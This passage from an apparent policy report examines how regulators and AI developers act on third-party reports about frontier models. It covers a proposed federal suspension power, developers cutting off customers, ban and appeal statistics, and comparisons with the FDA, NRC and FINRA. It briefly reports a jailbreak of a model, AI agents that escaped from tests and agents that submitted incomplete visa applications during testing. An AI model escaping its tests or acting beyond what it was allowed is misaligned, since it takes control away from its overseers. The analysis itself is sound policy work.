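The FRONTIER Act goes further than the state laws in two ways. A court could order a developer to comply with the reporting and registration rules, which might mean halting a model until the developer had filed its statement. The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes how this would work:

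1. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.
2. The secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary finding. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order expires after 45 days.
3. A final order needs a full written finding and expires after 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
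4. Each order must give its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court.

In June this procedure would have given Anthropic written reasons and a list of conditions for restoring Fable 5. The shutdown might not have been shorter, since Lutnick withdrew his order after 18 days and a provisional order can last 45. But Lutnick would first have had to find an imminent risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage, and the public evidence about Amazon's jailbreak falls well short of showing such a risk.

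Anthropic's main defence, that other AI models could produce the same results, might have been hard to sustain under the bill. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes publicly available information only if a source other than a general-purpose AI model provides it. Anthropic could still have relied on another part of the definition, which covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help "is not publicly available". The two passages are hard to reconcile, and the sponsors should clarify whether a developer can defend itself by comparing its model with rival models.

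The bill would also prevent states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers related to catastrophic risk. According to the summary, the sponsors have in mind laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. Developers would have a single set of rules, but if the under secretary's office were slow or understaffed, there might be no state programme to fall back on.

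According to the summary, the emergency power is the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An official with weak evidence of a catastrophe could therefore still turn to the export-control and procurement powers that Lutnick and Hegseth used.

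## AI companies that cut off their own customers

An AI developer can cut off a bank or software company that uses its model without any government official taking part. The developer sells access by contract and can usually end it on grounds set out in its own terms. The Constitution restrains only governments, so the customer has to rely on its contract for notice or a hearing. In the main disputes of 2025 and 2026, the accusing company also competed with the company it accused.

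### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several developers. SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, announced in June that it would buy the start-up behind Cursor for $60 billion in shares. It completed the purchase in August (Shah and Kalia, 2026). On 28 August OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November.

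OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company made the decision because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of breaking them. Its evidence concerned Twitter and xAI, both now part of SpaceX. It said that Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, but did not say which terms were broken, so it is hard to tell whether the breach resembled the misuse OpenAI feared. The evidence about xAI is stronger. According to OpenAI, Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms, and he had no obvious reason to admit this falsely. The press article OpenAI links to concerns distillation, which means training on another model's answers.

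The purchase made such misuse more tempting. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and was already training a model with Cursor. But this competition also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to withdraw. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal turned access to models into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex. Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more to OpenAI.

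OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the most its contract provided for. The contract let it cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership, so it did not have to prove a breach. Cursor would keep the existing models until November but get no new ones. Programmers could still connect their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor, although Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) notes that this would not work for autocomplete or background agents. OpenAI apparently worried less about individual programmers than about a bulk contract with SpaceX, even though, either way, the models' answers would appear in software that SpaceX owned.

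Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026). Cursor could therefore have absorbed the loss more easily than a deployer that had built its product on a single model.

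The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and adds its most advanced model, Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) mentions stronger protections on the use of the models and their output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic recounts TechCrunch's unconfirmed guesses that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI.

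Musk still controlled SpaceX in December, and the past breaches had not changed. If better contract terms were enough to restore OpenAI's confidence, it could have demanded them before announcing a cut-off. However, the announcement may have persuaded SpaceX to accept them.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude from OpenAI

In late July 2025, Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude through the API, the interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, which quotes the original report in Wired, cites a contract term that forbids customers from using Claude to build a competing product. An Anthropic spokesperson said that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5.

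The reports say that Anthropic informed OpenAI of the cut-off but mention no earlier warning. Anthropic published no logs, but OpenAI didn't deny using Claude. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI had connected internal tools to Claude to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety, and called this "industry standard". *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports OpenAI's explanation that it used the access for benchmarking and safety improvements.

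The disagreement was therefore about what the contract meant. Developers routinely compare their models with those of rivals and try to improve their own where they are weaker. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which makes it hard to say which use had breached the contract. Anthropic also had a clear commercial interest, since GPT-5 came out about a week later and competed with Claude for programmers.

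The cut-off did little damage to the public because OpenAI sold no product that ran on Claude. Windsurf, another coding tool, had fared worse two months earlier, when Anthropic withdrew most of the tool's direct supply of Claude models with, by Windsurf's account, less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf's users lost a service because of a purchase that then fell through.

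### False accounts and Chinese laboratories

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 false accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their own models on the answers. Earlier that month, OpenAI had also accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memorandum to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

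Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so it cited its regional restrictions as well as its rules against copying. It did not describe any warning to the account holders. Warning people who hide their identity would mostly help them hide it better, and they could hardly claim to have relied on a contract they obtained by deception.

Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses, data about the requests and, in some cases, information from industry partners. The partners' information counts as a third-party report, and Anthropic did not name the partners. The company published examples and totals but not the underlying records, so outsiders could not check who was behind the accounts.

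Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. A company could reach 150,000 exchanges by testing a rival's model on a few large benchmarks, but Anthropic said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind its answers step by step, which is useful material for training.

Anthropic needed less evidence to close the accounts than to accuse the three developers in public. It could ban a user for giving a false identity or being in a forbidden location, whatever the user did with the answers. Anthropic stood to gain commercially mainly from the public accusation, because the developers offer cheaper models and Anthropic used the episode to argue for stricter controls on chip exports to China.

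### Millions of bans and few reversals

Most users who lose access do so through routine enforcement, which rarely reaches the press. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. Earlier editions, which Anthropic (2025) began publishing in this form for 2024, allow a comparison:

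| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the latest period, the number of appeals was about 3.5% of the number of bans, and the number of reversals was about 0.37%. The share of bans that were wrong may be higher than 0.37%, because an innocent user may not appeal if opening an account with another company is quicker. Someone who runs thousands of false accounts also has little reason to appeal, since they expect to lose some.

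If one in ten wrongly banned users appeals and Anthropic reverses all of those bans, the 42,000 reversals imply 420,000 wrongful bans, or 3.7% of the total. If Anthropic reverses only half of those bans, the number is 840,000. No published data support either the appeal rate or the reversal rates assumed here, and the same figures are consistent with both a very accurate system and an inaccurate one.

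The success rate of appeals is also hard to interpret because of who reviews them. Anthropic tells banned users that its Safeguards team, which enforces the usage policy, can look into their case. A low rate may mean that the team makes few mistakes or that it seldom changes its mind. The rise to 10.6% may reflect more wrongful bans or more careful reviews. No AI Lockout, a campaign site, complains that ordinary users have only "a form and silence". An outside check of a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed, would be a better measure of wrongful bans than the success rate of appeals.

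The figures also don't separate free chatbot accounts from the accounts of businesses that run on the API, so a deployer can't use them to estimate its own risk.

### What the contracts allow

Anthropic's standard commercial terms in 2025 let the company end a contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. It also had to give 30 days' notice to end a contract for a serious breach, and the customer could keep the contract by correcting the breach in that time. Section 558(c) gives holders of federal licences a similar chance to comply.

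But the terms gave customers the least protection after an accusation, when they were most likely to need it. Anthropic could suspend a customer much faster if it reasonably believed that the customer was breaking the usage rules. It only had to make reasonable efforts to give written notice, and the terms excluded liability for the customer's losses. A competitor's report could be the basis for such a belief, and Anthropic did not have to show the customer the report.

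A large customer can negotiate better terms. Cursor's custom contract gave it 76 days, but also let OpenAI end the deal when Cursor's owner changed.

### EU rules on reasons, notice and appeals

European law gives customers of some online services rights that a contract cannot remove. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, covers companies that store information for their users. If such a company closes an account because the user's content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must give the user reasons by the time the closure takes effect. It must describe the facts, say whether it acted on someone else's notice and explain how to challenge the decision. It names the person who reported the user only where strictly necessary.

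The Act puts further duties on online platforms, which also spread users' information to the public, as social networks do:

- Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge to the platform, which may not decide the complaint by automated means alone.
- Article 21 lets them take the dispute to an independent certified body, though its decision is not binding.
- Article 23 requires a warning before the platform suspends someone who frequently posts manifestly illegal content. After a warning, the platform must also stop processing notices from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones.

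The last of these duties deters careless accusers, which the AI Act's complaints procedure does not do.

These duties probably do not protect a company that buys a model through an API. The developer sends each answer only to the customer who asked for it, not to the public, so Articles 20, 21 and 23 fit poorly. Article 17 might apply if the developer stored the customer's files and closed the account because of what they contained. That article would not have helped Cursor, because OpenAI objected to Cursor's owner. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some aspects of the Claude.ai website as covered by the Act and does not mention the API. This is Anthropic's own reading, but it fits the Act's definitions.

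Regulation 2019/1150 comes closer to what a deployer needs. It protects businesses that sell to consumers through services such as online marketplaces and app stores. Under Article 4, a service that wants to drop a business entirely must give reasons at least 30 days in advance, with exceptions for repeated breaches and for legal duties to act sooner. If it only suspends the business, it must give reasons by the time the suspension starts. The business can then clarify the facts through a complaints procedure. The reasons must include the contents of any third-party notification that led to the decision, so the business can answer a competitor's allegation point by point.

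The regulation covers only services that help businesses make direct transactions with consumers. A marketplace brings customers to a seller, whereas a model that a bank uses through an API is more like its electricity supply. A store for other companies' apps inside a chatbot could fall under the regulation, but an ordinary API contract almost certainly does not. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation.

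### The US rule on whom a data centre serves

On 19 November 2026 an interim rule from BIS, the US export-control office, gave the owners of some data centres a legal reason to turn customers away. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a large data centre that provides computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. If the data centre starts serving such companies later, its owner or operator must get the licence. Data centres that already supply them with significant computing power have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

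The threshold is 12 million units of "Total Processing Performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 760 Nvidia H100 chips together reach it. The new rule attaches the requirement to the chips, which partly avoids the doubts about BIS's power over cloud services.

The outcome then depends on what the supplier knows. In export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to ask. BIS expects chip suppliers to find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

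A rival's report that a customer has a hidden Chinese parent could make the operator doubt who owns the customer. The operator could investigate, apply for a licence or drop the customer. Dropping a small customer will often be cheapest, even if the report is weak, because wrongly keeping one could bring penalties. Anthropic made a similar calculation in June when it blocked every user of Fable 5.

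BIS reviews licence applications case by case, but the operator must apply and may decide not to. A customer wrongly linked to China would then have no refusal from BIS to challenge. Even the operator has limited protection, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including section 558(c). The customer could still sue the operator for breach of contract, though such contracts commonly let a supplier stop service when it believes the law requires it.

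## Outside reports in drug, nuclear and brokerage regulation

A data-centre operator that cuts off a customer because of a rival's report will probably never find out whether the report was right. Some older US regulators check outside reports and publish the results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules on petitions that drug makers file against competing products, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) investigates reports from plant workers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees stockbrokers, keeps a public record of customers' complaints.

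### Drug makers' petitions against generics

Anyone may file a citizen petition asking the FDA to take or refuse an action on a drug. Many petitions concern generics, cheaper copies that need FDA approval before they can compete with the brand. The brand's maker may ask for extra tests or dispute that the copy is bioequivalent, meaning the body absorbs it at the same rate as the original.

Such a petition can make money for the brand-name company even if the FDA denies it. The law professor Michael Carrier explains in *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* (2018) that the FDA has to address the merits of every petition, which can take specialists from several parts of the agency. If the FDA delays the generic's approval until they finish, the brand keeps its monopoly. Even a few months can bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games*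 (Feldman et al., 2017).

Carrier and Daryl Wander reviewed the petitions filed with the FDA from 2001 to 2010. Brand companies had filed 68% of them, and more than three quarters of the brands' petitions targeted generics. The FDA denied 81% of all petitions. Carrier and Carl Minniti then studied petitions from 2011 to 2015 that asked the FDA to act on a pending generic application. The FDA denied 92% of these, and 98% of those filed within six months of a patent or other exclusive right expiring.

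The second study covers a narrower group, so the rise from 81% to 92% doesn't prove that petitions got worse. The timing of petitions is more informative. Bayer filed one the day before its patent on the contraceptive device Mirena expired. A company that had found a real danger in a rival's product would have had little reason to wait until then. Feldman and colleagues also found that companies filed late in a last attempt to delay competition.

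Some companies filed repeatedly. ViroPharma, for example, sent the FDA 24 petitions and 22 other filings about a single drug for a dangerous gut infection. In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued, alleging that none of these filings contained supporting clinical data and that the delay had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Federal courts dismissed the case because ViroPharma had stopped filing years before the FTC sued.

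### The 2007 law against delay

In 2007, Congress tried to keep petitions from needlessly delaying generic drugs. Under section 505(q) of the drug statute, the FDA may delay a generic because of a petition only if the delay is necessary to protect public health. The petitioner must certify that it did not delay filing. Congress originally gave the FDA 180 days to decide on a petition and later cut this to 150. The FDA may also summarily reject an abusive petition.

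The number of petitions rose anyway. Karst (2012), in *New Study Examines Citizen Petitions; Concludes that Petitions are on the Rise*, reported Carrier and Wander's conclusion that the increase showed no sign of slowing. By 2017 the FDA had never used its power to reject a petition summarily, which requires it to find both that the petitioner's main purpose was delay and that the petition raises no valid issue "on its face". Officials can't tell a company's motive from a document about drug absorption, and they are understandably reluctant to dismiss a plausible safety concern after a quick look.

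The remaining delay is hard to measure. The FDA reported only ten delayed approvals between 2008 and 2015, but the true number is probably higher. The FDA does not count a delay if it answers the petition within the 150 days, even if the generic would otherwise have reached the market sooner. It also often announces the denial and the generic's approval at the same time, so outsiders can't tell whether the approval was waiting for the denial. Neither the FDA's reports nor the denial rates establish how much higher the true number is.

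Carrier would drop both conditions for summary rejection and have the FDA look at timing instead. This is sensible because officials can check dates more easily than motives. An AI authority could likewise ask a competitor when it first ran the test it is reporting and the reason for any delay. Amazon's report would have done well on timing, since Jassy passed it on two days after Fable 5 came out.

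### Petitions that were right

A high denial rate doesn't show that the reporters acted in bad faith, because the FDA may deny a sincere petition that offers too little evidence or asks for too much. Petitions from people and groups outside the drug and device industries have also had a low success rate, about 12.7%.

The heartburn drug ranitidine, sold as Zantac, shows what a regulator could miss by ignoring petitions. In September 2019 Valisure, an online pharmacy that tested the medicines it sold, told the FDA that it had found extremely high levels of NDMA, a probable cause of cancer, in ranitidine. The FDA replied that Valisure's method created NDMA by heating the samples, and its own tests found far less. But later tests showed that the level rose as the tablets aged or got warm, and in April 2020 the FDA asked manufacturers to withdraw all ranitidine from the US market. Valisure had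 greatly overstated the amount of NDMA, but an official who dismissed its report because of the faulty method would have missed a real problem with the drug.

Slow answers can also harm the regulator. Schmitt and Malecha (2025) argue that the FDA's failure to respond effectively to two petitions against the abortion drug mifepristone gave judges an opportunity to second-guess its scientific decisions. The FDA took almost 14 years to reject the first petition, filed in 2002. The Supreme Court threw out the resulting lawsuit in 2024, but only because the challengers lacked standing. Even a weak report therefore needs a reasoned answer within a reasonable time, and that takes staff. The FDA has complained that answering petitions leaves it fewer resources for its other work.

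### What happens to a nuclear worker's allegation

The NRC licenses the country's reactors and can order one to close. A worker who sees a fault can call its hotline, write to it or talk to one of the inspectors it stations at each plant. NRC's *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report* defines an allegation as a claim of impropriety or inadequacy "the validity of which has not been established". The definition requires no proof from the worker. The NRC handles an allegation in roughly this order:

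1. Staff write down each concern separately and send the worker a letter setting out how they have understood it. The worker can correct mistakes before anyone investigates the wrong thing.
2. A review board, made up of a senior manager, technical staff and, where necessary, lawyers and investigators, usually meets within 30 days. It meets sooner if there may be an immediate danger.
3. The board chooses how to check each concern. It can send inspectors, ask the plant's owner to investigate and reply in writing, or refer suspected deliberate wrongdoing to the NRC's own investigators.
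4. Staff tell the worker what they found and why.

Asking the owner to investigate saves the NRC time, but it lets the accused company collect the evidence. The board therefore avoids doing this if it would expose the worker or if the managers who would investigate are under suspicion. NRC staff also assess the owner's answer and may inspect the plant to confirm it.

The NRC normally keeps the reporting worker's name from the employer and removes details that would identify them. But it may disclose the name to deal with an urgent danger or comply with a court order, and it can hardly investigate a claim that a company punished someone without naming that person to the company. Colleagues on a small shift may also guess who made the report.

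An official who receives a tip about a frontier model could use much of this procedure. On 12 June, nobody had listed the individual claims in Amazon's report and given Anthropic the list to answer. The NRC doesn't normally give the plant's owner the worker's letter either, but it can describe the suspected fault in enough detail for the owner to check it.

### How many allegations prove correct

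The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* lists 415 allegations received between January 2022 and June 2026 about the 34 reactor sites that run alphabetically from Davis-Besse in Ohio to Surry in Virginia. These came from all sources outside the agency, not only from plant employees. For the same sites and period, *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* lists 78 substantiated allegations that led to a response by the regulator, equal to about 19% of the number received.

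The other 81% were not necessarily false. Some of the newest cases are probably still open. In others, inspectors may have been unable to settle what happened, or may have confirmed an event that broke no rule. But the 19% includes reports that were only partly right, because the NRC counts an allegation as substantiated if it upholds at least one concern, according to its *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received*.

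Plants also varied widely around the national average. At River Bend in Louisiana, 11 of 20 allegations were at least partly correct and led to a response, compared with 1 of 19 at Quad Cities in Illinois. An official who knew only the national average would have put too little trust in a report from River Bend and too much in one from Quad Cities.

The Saint Lucie nuclear plant in Florida had 4 allegations in 2023, 21 in 2024 and 3 in 2025. The NRC confirmed in its 2024 report that the plant's operations department had a chilled work environment, in which employees hesitate to raise safety concerns for fear of the consequences. About 79% of that year's chilled work environment concerns came from the NRC's south-eastern region, and 30% of those came from Saint Lucie, so the plant produced nearly a quarter of the national total. Several people in one department may have been describing the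 same managers, so the 21 allegations may not be independent evidence. A plant with no reports may still be unsafe, because its staff may be too frightened to speak.

When an allegation is confirmed, the licence holder usually corrects the violation while the plant keeps running. The consequences can be much greater if the report leads inspectors to a wider problem. In the 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at the company that ran the Millstone plant in Connecticut, reported that the company was moving hot fuel into a storage pool in a way its licence did not allow. The NRC investigated and found widespread failures to follow the plant's licence and design documents. By the spring of 1996 all three reactors were out of service, and the NRC required a vote of its commissioners before any could restart. One restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the third never did. The company also paid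 a $2.1 million fine.

Galatis's report gave the inspectors a reason to look, and the NRC based its demands on what they found. The report alone would not have justified closing three reactors for years. An AI authority could use an informant's report in the same way if it had staff who could inspect a developer. Whistleblower laws in California and Illinois give employees a way to report to officials, but neither state has a staff of AI inspectors like the NRC's.

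The NRC updates its counts of reports about each licence holder every month, with separate lists for reports from people working on site and for claims of discrimination. Publishing the counts lets outsiders compare plants without learning who complained. Protecting AI informants this way would be harder because there are few frontier developers and some have small safety teams.

### Customers' complaints about brokers

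FINRA publishes complaints about individual brokers, often before anyone has decided whether they are true. Its free website, BrokerCheck, shows a broker's employment history, regulatory penalties, and many of the complaints and legal claims customers have made. Brokerage firms have to report certain written complaints to FINRA, and the broker can add a comment. Publishing a complaint warns investors without taking away the broker's licence, so it is easier to justify on weak evidence, though an honest broker can still lose clients.

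The records help predict misconduct. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a settled customer dispute or a regulatory penalty. They left out complaints that had led to nothing, because an isolated complaint may come from a customer who lost money in a bad year. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

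A broker can ask to have a complaint removed, a process FINRA calls expungement. The grounds are that the claim is false, that it is factually impossible or clearly erroneous, or that the broker had no part in the events. An arbitrator normally considers the request first, and a court must then confirm the decision.

In practice, brokers could get customer complaints removed from their records too easily for many years. They often asked for removal after settling with the customer, who had been paid and had no reason to attend the hearing, so the arbitrators heard only the broker's side. The Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association, whose members represent customers, examined settled cases in which brokers requested removal. Arbitrators granted it in 89% of cases from January 2007 to May 2009, and in 97% from then through 2011.

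The association has an interest in the subject, and its figures could simply mean that brokers asked for deletion only when the complaint was baseless. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob tested this in *Deleting Misconduct* (2021) by tracking brokers' later conduct. Brokers who had complaints deleted were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. They should have behaved about as well as anyone else if arbitrators had removed only false complaints, so many of the deleted complaints had evidently contained useful information.

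FINRA tightened the rules in October 2023. A broker who seeks to have a complaint removed in a separate case now needs the unanimous agreement of three specially trained arbitrators, chosen at random. State regulators get notice and can take part, so somebody may argue against the broker even if the customer stays away. The rules also set time limits on requests. An AI authority that allowed developers to clear false reports from their records would likewise need someone to argue against removal, because a user who has received a refund has little reason to defend an old complaint.

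Collecting complaints achieves little if nobody acts on them. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, which relied partly on upheld customer complaints to identify at least 13 firms it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it may lean towards finding fault, but it used public records that others can check.

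### Alpine Securities and the power to expel

A firm that wants to deal in securities with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can close its business. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, decided in November 2024, the D.C. Circuit considered whether a private body may expel a member before the government has reviewed the case.

A FINRA panel had found that Alpine, a brokerage firm in Utah, took customers' money and charged them unreasonable fees. The panel ordered Alpine to stop and ordered its expulsion from FINRA. While Alpine was appealing within FINRA, the enforcement staff accused it of thousands of violations of the order to stop and began a faster proceeding to expel it. An expulsion in that proceeding would have taken effect immediately. Alpine could then have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, to reverse it, but a brokerage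 that can't trade may not survive until the SEC decides.

The court held that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that this arrangement was unconstitutional. A private body may help the government regulate, but only as its subordinate, and FINRA's decision would have been final in practice. The court therefore barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had passed. FINRA could continue its proceeding in the meantime, though one judge would have stopped it altogether.

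The ruling was preliminary, and the court did not decide whether Alpine had mistreated its customers. It also did not rely on the *Mathews* test, because its reasoning concerned who makes the decision. A private AI regulator could give a developer a careful hearing and still lack the power to exclude that developer unilaterally.

### The proposal for a FINRA for AI

The idea of such a regulator became prominent in July 2026. On 14 July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA. Axios published an exclusive interview with him the same day (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, one of the developers the body would examine.

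Three days later Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar plan. In *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, Eastland and Cook wrote that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it, and Trump had not yet seen it. These details came from unnamed people familiar with the matter, and later accounts such as Kahn's repeat Bloomberg's report without independently confirming it. A White House official said only that the administration was considering multiple proposals. Eastland and Cook present the plan as a response to companies' complaints that the government's interventions were ad hoc.

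Hassabis's body would set benchmarks that define a frontier model and would test such models for dangerous abilities. Developers would at first submit them voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, the scheme would become a licence, because a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Amodei wanted a government agency with power from the first day to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

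*Alpine* matters most if testing changes from voluntary to compulsory. If the private body could then refuse or withdraw a pass with immediate effect, a developer could make the same argument as Alpine. A safer design would have the body recommend withdrawals and a government agency decide on them, though the agency would need a way to act quickly in an emergency. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them. Congress gave it that authority for the securities industry, so a compulsory scheme for AI would probably need a new law.

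Hassabis's body would also share FINRA's independence problem, because developers would provide most of its money. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who said its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them now and then than to comply. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding with that of the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but the public members' interests can change over time. The Council's article recommends that AI companies' money not fund the work of defining what counts as safe. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, draws a stricter conclusion from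 financial history and would give self-regulatory bodies only a narrow role beside public oversight.

Hassabis's plan has no equivalent of BrokerCheck, FINRA's public record of complaints. He would have developers work with the body on critical vulnerabilities that appear after release, but he does not say how a user, employee or rival would report one, or whether the developer would see the report. A public register could fill part of this gap, but it would need more editing than BrokerCheck because a published jailbreak, unlike a complaint about a broker's fees, can help an attacker. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that tests of frontier models would soon produce findings that are themselves national security secrets, which no FINRA examination has ever done.

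Complaints about brokers also have a more settled method of checking than complaints about AI models. An examiner can compare a customer's claim with account statements and FINRA's rules. There is less agreement on how to test an AI model, and the council's article adds that a certificate that was accurate on the day of the test may not be accurate after the model is updated.

By October the administration was giving more attention to what developers report about themselves. Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, said the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He called incident reporting a central priority and was considering making it mandatory. His example was 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's AI agents submitted through the State Department's website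 during tests between May and August. The Force could still recommend a body like FINRA in its report to Trump.

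## How much weight a report deserves

Authorities have acted on outside reports after months of testing, after a few hours and, in Montrym's case, without any check at all.

| Case | Who reported | Subject of the check | Who checked | How long it took | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Amazon; at least five other companies also called | Amazon's findings, though officials published no results | The NSA, according to officials | Less than a day before the order | Both models went offline; the order lasted 18 days |
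| The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, 2026 | A vendor and a software supplier, in part | Whether the record supported the fear of sabotage | A federal judge, after the designation | Almost six months | She set one designation aside; an appeals court upheld the other |
| AI agents that escaped from tests, 2026 | The press, for some of the incidents | The number of incidents and their effects in the EU | The European Commission, by questioning the companies | Still open in early December | No restriction so far |
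| Ranitidine, 2019–2020 | Valisure, an online pharmacy | The level of NDMA in the tablets | The FDA, partly through its own tests | About seven months | The drug left the US market |
| Montrym's driving licence | A police officer, with a second as witness | Nothing before the suspension | Nobody; the law left no discretion | No time | A 90-day suspension, which the Supreme Court upheld |

By the time the FDA acted on ranitidine, other tests had confirmed a problem, so it no longer had to rely on Valisure's word.

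Massachusetts could more easily do without a check because the officer who made the report had seen the driver refuse a test. Amazon's researchers had also seen Fable 5's output themselves, but whether it was dangerous was a matter of judgement.

### What a single report shows

The weight a report deserves depends on how likely that kind of reporter is to complain about a dangerous model, compared with a safe one.

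In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 20 (2%) are in serious breach of their safety conditions. Users report 60% of those 20 and 5% of the other 980, which makes 12 correct reports and 49 false ones. One user's report therefore raises the probability of a breach from 2% to about 20% (12 of 61). Competitors also report 60% of the breaches, but they report 20% of the other 980 models, perhaps because a false alarm can win them customers. Only 12 of their 208 reports are correct, so one competitor's report raises the probability to only about 6%.

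Now suppose the authority has a reproducible test that catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 2% of sound models:

| Probability of a serious breach | After a user's report | After a competitor's report |
|---|---|---|
| Report alone | 20% | 6% |
| Report, and the test flags the model | 92% | 73% |
| Report, but the test clears the model | 2.4% | 0.6% |

The test matters more than the reporter. If it flagged a model that nobody had reported, the probability would already be about 48%.

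These figures assume that the test's errors are independent of the reporter's. A competitor could break this assumption by running fifty tests on a rival's model and reporting only the one the model failed. The authority should therefore choose the test itself or ask what other tests the competitor ran.

The 2% rate of false alarms is also optimistic for jailbreaks. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports Anthropic's claim that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak. If that is right, a test for whether anyone can get a single forbidden answer would flag almost every sound model, and officials would learn almost nothing from a positive result. A useful test has to measure how serious the bypass is.

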